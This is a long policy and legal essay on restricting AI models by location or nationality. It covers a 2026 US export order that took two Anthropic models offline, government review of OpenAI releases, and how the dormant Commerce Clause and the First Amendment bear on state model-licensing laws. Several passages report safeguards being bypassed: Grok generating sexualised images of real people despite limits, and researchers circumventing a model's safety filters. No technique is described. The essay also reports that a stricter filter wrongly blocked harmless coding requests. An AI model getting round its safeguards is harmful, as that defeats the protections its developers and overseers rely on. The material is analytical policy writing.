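xAI tried a narrower restriction in January 2026, after people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children. X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where such images were illegal. The limits did not hold at first. Within days the Guardian, a British newspaper, found that the standalone version of Grok would still turn photographs of clothed women into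 videos of them stripping to bikinis. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting sexualised edits from Grok later that month.

The Guardian's test is poor evidence about how accurately xAI located people, because the standalone product apparently lacked a restriction that X had announced for its own product, so users had no need to hide their location. To confine a model, an authority would have to check every product that gives people access to it, including those run by other companies.

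### Access through other companies, and open weights

Many people use a foundation model without dealing with its developer. A bank may build one into its customer service, or a software firm may sell an assistant that runs on a model it rents through an API. The company's server sends the request, so the developer sees the server's internet address. If the server is in Virginia, a customer in New York appears to be in Virginia, even though nobody has tried to hide the customer's location.

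The developer could require the bank to locate its own customers and block those in New York. The developer would then depend on the honesty and skill of the bank and of any other company the bank passed the service to. Staff who work from home can also be hard to locate, because they may reach the internet through the head office's network. Participants in the Internet Architecture Board's workshop noted that a location in a database could refer to the user, the point where traffic leaves a network, the network's equipment, or the jurisdiction that regulates it. An approval rule would have to specify which of these counts.

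Cloud companies could do some of this work, since many developers offer their models through them. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These proposals concern customers that rent many chips to train a model, and such customers are few and easy to identify. Requests to a finished model, however, are small, very numerous and often generated by software, and checking each one would intrude more on users' privacy. It seems more practical to require cloud companies to verify their business customers and to make those customers responsible for their own users. This rule would protect a state reasonably well against a careless business customer, such as a bank, but not against a dishonest reseller.

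Once a model's weights are public, only the companies that host it for local customers can enforce a geographic restriction. People who run the model on their own machines make no request that anyone could refuse, so Ansari treats this use as a gap in coverage.

### An illustration of the errors

Suppose a hosted service has 10 million users, 1 million of them in a state that has refused approval. Assume the developer correctly identifies 95 per cent of the users inside the state and mistakenly places 1 per cent of those outside within it. The 95 per cent rate is better than MaxMind's estimate for American states, so the developer would probably need more than IP addresses to achieve it.

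The developer fails to block 50,000 of the million people inside and wrongly blocks 90,000 of the 9 million outside. Small changes in the assumptions affect the two errors differently.

| Case | People inside who keep access | People outside wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| The developer identifies only 80% of those inside | 200,000 | 90,000 |
| A fifth of those inside successfully conceal their location | 240,000 | 90,000 |
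| Four in five of those wrongly blocked prove where they are | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| The state has 100,000 of the users, not 1 million | 5,000 | 99,000 |

In the third case, 200,000 people evade the fence and the developer misses 5 per cent of the other 800,000, or 40,000 people. Evasion lets through five times as many people as error does, so better databases would do little for the refusing state. Assuming that a fifth of people evade the fence is modest compared with the share of Pornhub viewing that continued despite its blocks, although that study measured time rather than people.

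In the last case, where the state is small, the developer correctly blocks 95,000 people inside it and wrongly blocks 99,000 outside it, so most of those who lose access live under governments that never refused the model. The rate of misplacement would probably be lower for a small state, since databases have fewer addresses to assign to it by mistake, but it would have to be much lower to eliminate the problem.

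Letting people prove their location helps, but residents of other states must then hand over device data or documents because of a law they had no say in. This is a mild version of Frazier's objection about consent, and it applies even if the developer keeps a separate version for the refusing state.

Developers can also reduce one error by increasing the other. A developer that faces a fine for every local user it misses will block anyone whose location is doubtful, which will mostly burden people outside the state. Goldsmith and Volokh prefer laws that make reasonable efforts at geolocation a defence, which would weaken this incentive. They also argue that the availability of geolocation should count in favour of state internet laws when companies challenge them under the Constitution.

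### What the fence is for

Many of the harms that state legislators worry about happen to the person using the service. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to self-harm, or give a tenant bad legal advice. If New York refuses to approve a model for such reasons, and geographic blocking stops 95 per cent of New Yorkers from using it, the state has prevented most of that harm. The other 5 per cent are still exposed, but few consumer protection laws do better.

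This assumes that the people who get through are no more vulnerable than the rest, which may be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to cut back on pornography after the blocks, apparently because more of them concealed their location. If the teenagers most drawn to a harmful chatbot are also the most determined to reach it, the 5 per cent of users who get past a block could account for far more than 5 per cent of the harm. A block would still protect people who had never sought the service out.

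Confining a service by location can also help prevent some accidents. If New York's authority thinks a model is too unreliable to manage hospital prescriptions or a water system, it can keep the model out of local hospitals and utilities. These institutions are easy to identify, and they have little reason to hide where they are.

Confining a model to the places that approve it does very little to prevent a catastrophe, because an attacker can target New York from Ohio or from any country that allows the model. In the illustration, 9 million people would still be entitled to use the model even if the developer made no mistakes, and it would take only one of them to carry out an attack. A state line would also not stop the spread of a pathogen designed with the model's help.

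National restrictions have the same limit, although a country can combine them with other defences. A government that refuses a model can reduce misuse by people within its borders, and may find them easier to investigate than people abroad. This could be useful if most of the likely attackers are local, but it is much less useful against foreign intelligence services or criminal groups, which can choose where to work from.

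A catastrophic attack could be launched from outside a state, so the state's refusal to approve a model protects its residents mainly if it changes what the developer does elsewhere. The developer might fix or withhold the model for everyone if losing New York's customers would be too expensive. The more reliable the geofence, the less likely this is, because the developer can give up New York and keep selling in the other 49 states.

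## The June 2026 order to keep foreign nationals off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its AI models, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. This is the closest any American authority has come to refusing approval for a frontier model. The restriction came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

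### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Fear of licensing had already delayed the order Trump signed on 2 June. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the president that morning, reportedly to pass on industry worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The draft allowed for a 90-day review before release for developers that volunteered, which the signed version shortened to 30 days.

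The text in the Federal Register describes a review that works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

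The government cannot refuse a model at any of these steps. But the disclaimer only provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, and a later section preserves the powers that other laws give to federal departments. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, so it could restrict a model without relying on the order. The agencies also had 60 days to design the voluntary review, so no agreed procedure existed in June.

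### Released on Tuesday, withdrawn on Friday

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers "to ensure compliance" and kept its other models running. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had disabled them for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

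The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so an export order could cover access by a foreign engineer in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

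The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter relied partly on rules about foreign military intelligence, which the regulations tie to specific countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual grounds for concern, but it knew of no precedent for using those rules to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the more basic problem that users of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights. Commerce might have argued that each answer was an export, but the letter targeted the models themselves, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as a release.

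The head of that bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Commerce then withdrew the licence requirement, so courts may not rule on the theory until the department uses it again.

Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and says they could produce the same results without any bypass. In its first statement, it argued that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all frontier releases, because no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. Anthropic has an obvious interest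 in this argument, but any authority that certifies safeguards still faces the serious problem of deciding how bad a flaw must be before the certificate lapses.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, thus returned first, to users the government had vetted. On 30 June Commerce wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

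In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, called a classifier, which by the company's own measurements blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. This figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the filter blocks techniques nobody has reported yet. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

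The improved classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent so that they would catch more of the dangerous ones. It did not publish a figure for the additional false alarms. It also did not announce a separate version for foreigners, so programmers in Brazil or Japan apparently got the stricter filter too, regardless of what their own governments thought of the old one.

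The dispute was over safeguards, and Anthropic settled it in less than three weeks by changing them. The company reported no change to the underlying model. New safeguards would not have been enough if the government had wanted a model that could not find software flaws at all.

The Amazon report does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards for its selected users. Commerce may have worried about any foreign national having access to the model's abilities, a concern the new filter on Fable would not have addressed. Access to Mythos remained limited after the controls ended, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should get it.

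Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score such flaws. The draft rates each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale could help regulators tell urgent flaws from minor ones. But the companies whose models would face recall are writing it, so a regulator would want to check the scores itself.

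### Why a geographic fence would not have worked

Because the order restricted access by nationality, blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied it. A French engineer working in Chicago, for example, would still have had access.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of each user, and business customers would have had to do the same for their staff. Greenberg Traurig warns that such an order can also cover internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a model. A foreign contractor could therefore count as a user without ever opening an Anthropic account.

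A nationality rule does not necessarily shut a model down worldwide. Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. With a month's notice, it might have offered Fable to people who could prove they were American, though proving it would have considerably reduced their privacy. The 26 June clearance relied on a list of organisations, which are much easier to verify than millions of individuals, but a list excludes everyone who is not on it.

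Nationality may not have been the government's main concern. When Commerce lifted the controls, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, and the company's announcement describes no nationality check. Officials seem to have wanted stronger safeguards and used export law because it was available. If so, the case says little about whether a government determined to exclude foreigners could do so. It is better evidence that one country's export controls can remove a model from every country at once.

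### OpenAI's limited preview

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first such request to an American developer before a launch. A source told Axios that officials were worried because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's.

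The preview opened on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each participant. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had shared the companies' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it supplied names and received feedback. The difference matters little if OpenAI would have dropped any company that officials objected to.

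OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to vet its customers. It said publicly that the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The Commerce Department's testing centre then examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions.

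The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The review therefore seems to have affected the product as well as its timing.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The export order showed every developer what the government could do to a company that displeased it, and OpenAI accepted a request for limits two weeks later. Dean Ball, who proposed the private certifiers and once advised the Trump administration, also sees an informal licensing regime, with no consistent rules or firm limits on the government's power.

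The White House denies that it approves model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The official cited the June executive order and described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

The official's denial was formally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI was not under an order. It fits Anthropic's case badly, because for 18 days Commerce required a licence for foreign users, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

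A better test of whether the system is voluntary is what happens to a developer that refuses. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If that is accurate, the company turned down a request and then received an order. OpenAI had good reason to consider that it might also receive an order if it refused. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of an export order may have been only one of its reasons for agreeing.

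For developers of closed models with strong hacking abilities, "licensing in fact" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026. They could lawfully release a model without asking the government, but ignoring an objection would have been reckless. The government's power over them was less secure than it would have been under a statutory licence, because a court might have rejected its use of export law. It was also less predictable, because developers had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no settled way to appeal.

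To illustrate the danger, the Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other party's. But it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In its first statement, Anthropic also supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Both organizations object more to the administration's discretion than to the power itself.

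### The review since August

On 3 August the White House said it had completed its framework, which it has not published. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

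Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit near-final versions. That makes the test more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

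The secrecy favours companies that were included in the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria or who the trusted partners are. Classified hacking tests may need protection because they could reveal what attackers should look for, but that is a weak reason to hide deadlines, eligibility rules or the process for choosing partners.

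The framework does not cover open models, and it states that it does not restrict them once released. They are therefore not subject to its review before publication, the only stage when an authority could block them completely. The framework does not cover Chinese developers either. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

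The clearest public example of the review since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed in September that the administration had examined the model before release. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it". OpenAI had already chosen to slow the release to add safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company launched Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations, with wider access due within days. Neither account mentions a government demand for delay. Astra's review may have gone more smoothly than GPT-5.6's because officials now had a procedure, or because OpenAI had learned what they wanted.

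The administration has since put more weight on self-regulation by companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order's government scrutiny with the six-company accord of 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

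## What the US Constitution allows a single state to require

If a state wanted to hold back a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, it would need a law of its own, and the developer could challenge that law in court. The developer would mainly argue that the law interferes with trade between states and that it restricts speech. Under current case law, a state can probably require developers to publish safety plans and can probably keep an unapproved hosted model from its own residents. Its power to block a release in the rest of the country is much more doubtful.

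### Three tests for laws that affect other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct this commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The most settled rule under the dormant Commerce Clause is that a state may not favour its own firms over those from elsewhere. A Texas approval regime that exempted Texas developers would almost certainly be struck down, but state AI laws rarely distinguish between in-state and out-of-state developers.

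A law that treats everyone alike must still pass the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which it stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test favours the state, because a challenger who shows that the burden slightly outweighs the benefits still loses. Goldsmith and Volokh add that the Supreme Court has never made clear how to do this balancing, and that some justices doubt judges can estimate economic effects at all.

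Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution separately bars state laws that control conduct in other states. In two cases from the 1980s, the Supreme Court struck down New York and Connecticut laws that made alcohol suppliers promise not to charge more there than in certain other states. The laws in effect controlled prices elsewhere. In the later case, *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court wrote that a state may not adopt a law whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond its borders. Taken literally, this rule would threaten many ordinary laws, because national companies often change what they do in one state to comply with another's law.

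### From a borderless internet to a divisible one

The bar on a state controlling conduct outside its borders was once a serious obstacle to state internet laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal district court struck down a New York law against sending minors certain sexual material online. The court believed that websites could not turn away visitors from a particular state, and concluded that New York was therefore imposing its law on the whole country. It also considered the burden on interstate commerce extreme and the benefit small, since New York could not stop similar material from arriving from abroad. Several appeals courts followed this reasoning, mostly in cases about similar laws.

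That reasoning depended on a technical limitation that companies later overcame. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, heard a challenge to a California law that required captions on CNN's online videos. The court held that CNN, which is based in Georgia, could turn on captions for visitors from California and leave the site unchanged for everyone else. CNN already showed different home pages to people in different countries.

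In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a state may require online retailers to collect its sales tax even if they have no premises there. The Court also suggested that affordable software could eventually help small sellers cope with the many different tax rules.

*Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021) is closer to the problem of a single national model. Kentucky limited price rises during emergencies. Amazon made outside sellers set one price for the whole country and did not let them exclude a state, so sellers who obeyed Kentucky's limit had to charge less everywhere. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law anyway, because Amazon could have chosen to run its marketplace differently.

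Goldsmith and Volokh conclude from such cases that a state's power over an online service should usually depend on whether the service can reliably and cheaply tell which state its users are in. If it can, it is in much the same position as McDonald's, which has to write different franchise contracts for different states. They do not require perfect accuracy, and they accept that compliance might be an undue burden for some small companies. AI services that rely on internet addresses may still struggle to locate users reliably, because these addresses are much better at identifying a user's country than a user's state.

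Goldsmith and Volokh test the rule on an imaginary social network that keeps people with criminal records out of the areas children can visit. If Wisconsin banned discrimination against people with criminal records, the network could comply by letting its Wisconsin users with records talk to other people in Wisconsin and hiding them from everyone else. A broader law might also entitle them to talk to users in Iowa, which would change the service there. Goldsmith and Volokh find this case harder but still think the argument for Wisconsin's power is strong.

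### What the pork case changed

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the California pig-confinement law that Frazier distinguishes from rules on models. Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that the decision supports their thesis. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it controls conduct elsewhere in practice. The Court reinterpreted its alcohol decisions as concerning deliberate discrimination against outsiders.

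The justices disagreed about the balancing test. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges could not weigh Californians' moral and health interests against farmers' costs, because the two have no common measure. Gorsuch and Thomas also joined Justices Sotomayor and Kagan in concluding that the pork producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce, since producers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The four relied on a 1978 decision that let Maryland bar oil companies from running petrol stations, in which the Court said the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred methods of operation.

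Goldsmith and Volokh conclude that lower courts should follow the four-justice opinion, because it decides the case on the narrowest ground. If they are right, a developer can't defeat a state law just by showing that it would rather offer one model nationwide.

The vote was less favourable to states than the result suggests. Five justices, the four dissenters and Barrett, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, although Barrett did not think judges could do the balancing. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test. In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts cited an estimated cost increase of 9.2 per cent, possible harm to the pigs, and effects on farmers who did not sell in California. A developer could make similar claims about lost quality and changes to models that people in other states use.

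### Post's reply

Post argues in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that knowing what state law requires is harder than finding out where users are. Besides the states, the United States has nearly 39,000 county, municipal and township governments, many with their own rules. For example, a user in Maryland might post a job advertisement that asks for a photograph and excludes Scientologists, and a user in California might want to read it. The website's operator can use location software to identify which jurisdictions' laws to check, but still has to work out whether those laws allow the site to show the advertisement.

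Post also thinks geolocation has increased the burden of state law. In 1997 the operator of a website in Kansas could ignore New York's indecency law because the operator could not identify New Yorkers. Goldsmith and Volokh would require an operator who can identify them to either follow New York's law or block New Yorkers, and to do the same for every other place.

Post's most original objection is that it is illogical to charge businesses for not taking part in interstate trade. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts has to deal with Connecticut law only if it decides to expand there, but a website is available in Connecticut by default, so its owner has to pay for technology to stay out.

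These objections are much weaker against laws on hosted frontier models. Only a few states have passed such laws, and California and Illinois have limited what their cities and counties can add. The companies want customers in every state and can afford lawyers to read the statutes. But Post's point about defaults is stronger for open weights than for his lemonade website, because a developer has no way to keep the weights out of Connecticut once they are public.

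### An investor's case against state model laws

Opponents of state model laws argue that AI developers lack the options pork producers had. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and benefits financially when their legal costs are low. They would let states punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI, but leave regulation of the national model market to Congress.

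Perault and Ramaswamy mainly argue that a developer may be unable to leave a state. If another company builds a product on the developer's model and offers it in New York, the developer may be liable there even if it has never dealt with a New Yorker. Forbidding use in New York would not solve the problem, because people could easily ignore the ban. A developer also cannot separate its New York operations when the law requires a safety plan covering the whole company. Many AI products are free, so the developer may have no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might call free access just another preferred business method, but they reply that New York could then end free access for every American.

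They also question the benefits. A malicious developer could complete the required paperwork and still release something harmful, and a small company might neglect everyday safety problems because it is busy writing about catastrophes.

The argument about small companies does not fit the frontier laws that states have since enacted, because those laws place their heaviest duties on large developers. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025 about broader proposals, including a version of New York's RAISE Act that could have blocked a model's release. Their argument about leaving a state holds up better, but it applies mainly to open weights and to models that reach users through other companies. A developer that sells directly to the public can refuse accounts in New York, even if some people get around the block.

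### Applying the tests to three possible laws

The outcome of a challenge would depend heavily on what the state required. The table compares a duty to publish a safety plan, a ban on offering an unapproved model to residents, and a ban on releasing an unapproved model anywhere if it was developed in the state.

| | Safety plan | Residents' ban | Worldwide release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against other states | None, if every developer has the same duty | None, if approval does not favour local firms | None on its face, since it burdens local developers |
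| Burden on other states | The cost of writing and publishing | Small if the developer can block the state or offer a second version there; large for open weights | Nobody elsewhere can get the model |
| Local benefit | Uncertain | Protects local users, but does little against attackers elsewhere | Possibly large, unless developers move away |
| Control of conduct elsewhere | Requires a description of it | Only through the developer's response | Direct |
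| Likely result | Upheld | Probably upheld for hosted models | Doubtful |

The safety-plan law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A developer can't write a plan that covers only its conduct in New York, but the plan costs so little that this hardly matters. Doubts about whether such plans prevent disasters would not defeat the law either, because the challenger has to show a clearly excessive burden.

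California's SB 53 could still cover too many companies. Post notes that the constitutional guarantee of due process, separately from the Commerce Clause, requires a real connection between a company and the state that regulates it. Read literally, SB 53 requires no such connection, so a company that trained a model abroad and never did business in California would have a good argument that the state could not fine it. The law could remain valid for everyone else.

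The residents' ban most closely resembles the pork law. New York would regulate what companies offer in New York, and a developer could meet the authority's requirements, keep a separate version for the state, or stay out. The ban would be easier to defend if it excused developers that made reasonable efforts to determine where their users are.

New York would have more trouble showing a benefit if the law were meant to prevent catastrophes, since an attacker in Ohio could still use the model. The state's lawyers could reply that developers would make their models safer everywhere to avoid losing New York. But that benefit would come from the same nationwide change that the state was asking the court to leave out of the burden.

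### When a developer would rather change the model everywhere

Suppose New York refuses to approve a model until the developer makes it less willing to discuss computer security. The developer could block users in New York or add a stricter filter only for them, but finds it simpler to apply the filter to everyone, including people in Texas.

Under the reasoning in *Online Merchants Guild* and the four-justice opinion in *Ross*, New York did not legally cause the effect on Texas, because the developer had other options and chose the one it preferred. On Frazier's view, and perhaps that of the dissenters in *Ross*, the effect counts regardless of the developer's reasons. The first position seems better here because a separate filter is fairly cheap. If courts counted every nationwide change that a company made for convenience, companies could weaken the states' powers by refusing to offer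 regional versions.

The developer has less choice if New York demands a change to pretraining, which would require a second training run. The developer can still leave New York, and the four justices treated withdrawal from California as a real option for pork producers. Frazier's estimate of a billion dollars for two models therefore may not help a developer in court as much as it would in Congress. But it could matter to a court that balanced burdens against benefits, and the four justices left open the possibility that further facts would change the result.

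A developer that releases open weights may be unable to serve Texas without also serving New York. If New York fined the developer whenever a resident obtained the weights, the only safe course would be not to publish them. The law would then come close to a national ban, and Goldsmith and Volokh's argument would not support it. The law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it instead required the developer to refuse downloads that appeared to come from New York and forbade local companies to host the model.

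### A state that tries to control release everywhere

If California banned laboratories from releasing a model anywhere in the world without its approval, a laboratory in San Francisco would need California's permission to serve a customer in Dallas, even if Texas had no objection. Geolocation could not make this a local rule, because the ban would apply wherever the customer was.

The Supreme Court objected to a very similar requirement in both of its alcohol cases, where state laws forced a merchant to get regulatory approval in one state before making a deal in another. It is unclear how much of this objection survives *Ross*, since the Court now reads those cases as about discrimination, and California would be burdening its own companies. But some courts still enforce a limit. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on insulin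 prices. The law covered manufacturers' sales to wholesalers if the insulin eventually reached someone in Minnesota, and the court held that it controlled the price of transactions outside the state.

California could answer that it was regulating what a local company did in California, where it prepares the model and decides to release it. States regulate factories even when most of the products go elsewhere. The company would also have a voice in California politics, unlike the Texan customer. Both points make the law easier to defend than one that covered developers with no presence in California.

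The balancing test would be unusually difficult to apply. The ban would deprive people everywhere of a model, but it might protect Californians from attackers everywhere, which a ban limited to California residents could not do. Judges would have to weigh the loss of a product against a small chance of mass death. Much of the benefit would disappear if the company could move its training to Nevada. Legislators would also have to decide where a model counts as developed when the staff work in three states and the computers are in a fourth, or when the developer starts from another company's model.

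Florida's attorney general is trying to restrict how OpenAI, a company based in California, develops its models. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September James Uthmeier asked a state court to temporarily bar the company from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval. Some of his other requests are expressly limited to Florida, such as an order to stop offering ChatGPT to minors there.

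Uthmeier is relying on existing law, including Florida's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices, so the case does not directly test a state approval regime. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the injunction provision he cites is "effective throughout the state", and an order probably would not bind OpenAI elsewhere. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

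### Licensing models and free speech

A developer might also argue that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. The same objection would apply if Congress, rather than a state, required the licence.

Mark and Scher think constitutional protection depends on which part of a model the government restricts. They expect courts to protect the algorithms, which researchers publish and discuss, but probably not the weights. They also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, because those people have speech rights even though the model does not.

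The distinction between algorithms and weights draws on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to share his encryption program. The district court held that software could be speech. In Mark and Scher's account, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that machines run and people do not normally read. Weights resemble object code in this respect, but the case is not binding precedent, so a developer could still argue that weights are speech.

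Even if the First Amendment protects models, Mark and Scher expect an approval regime to survive a court challenge if its procedures are fair to applicants. They are more doubtful that classifying AI research would survive, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A state that wanted to license models would therefore be wise not to restrict papers about them.

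Constitutional rules on procedure could change who bears the burden of proof in an approval regime. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, allow prompt court review, and prove in court that the film was unprotected speech. Most AI approval proposals instead make the developer prove that the model is safe. If courts applied the *Freedman* rules strictly, the state would have to prove that the model is dangerous, which would make approval more like recall. Courts are less demanding when a licence does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. A state would therefore have a better case for refusing a model that breaks into computers on its own than one that gives offensive answers.

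Disclosure rules raise a different problem because they require a company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge in California considered a state law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge found that the law was probably valid because it gave customers information that could help them choose between models. xAI, which challenged the law, argued that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' output, but the judge found nothing in the statute to support this.

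The ruling helps states that require safety plans, though a court might consider a plan for preventing biological attacks less relevant to a customer's choice than a list of data sources. Perault and Ramaswamy point to Ninth Circuit decisions against disclosure laws for social media companies. xAI's training-data case was still pending in the same court in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

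### The Commerce Clause question that Colorado left open

The best chance so far to learn how these doctrines apply to state AI laws came in April 2026, when xAI challenged Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) says the company made claims under the Commerce Clause, the First Amendment, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, complained that the law reached development and deployment entirely outside the state.

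xAI also said it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model to comply, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. A court might have had to decide whether the company could make those changes for Colorado alone and, if so, whether its wish to keep one version mattered.

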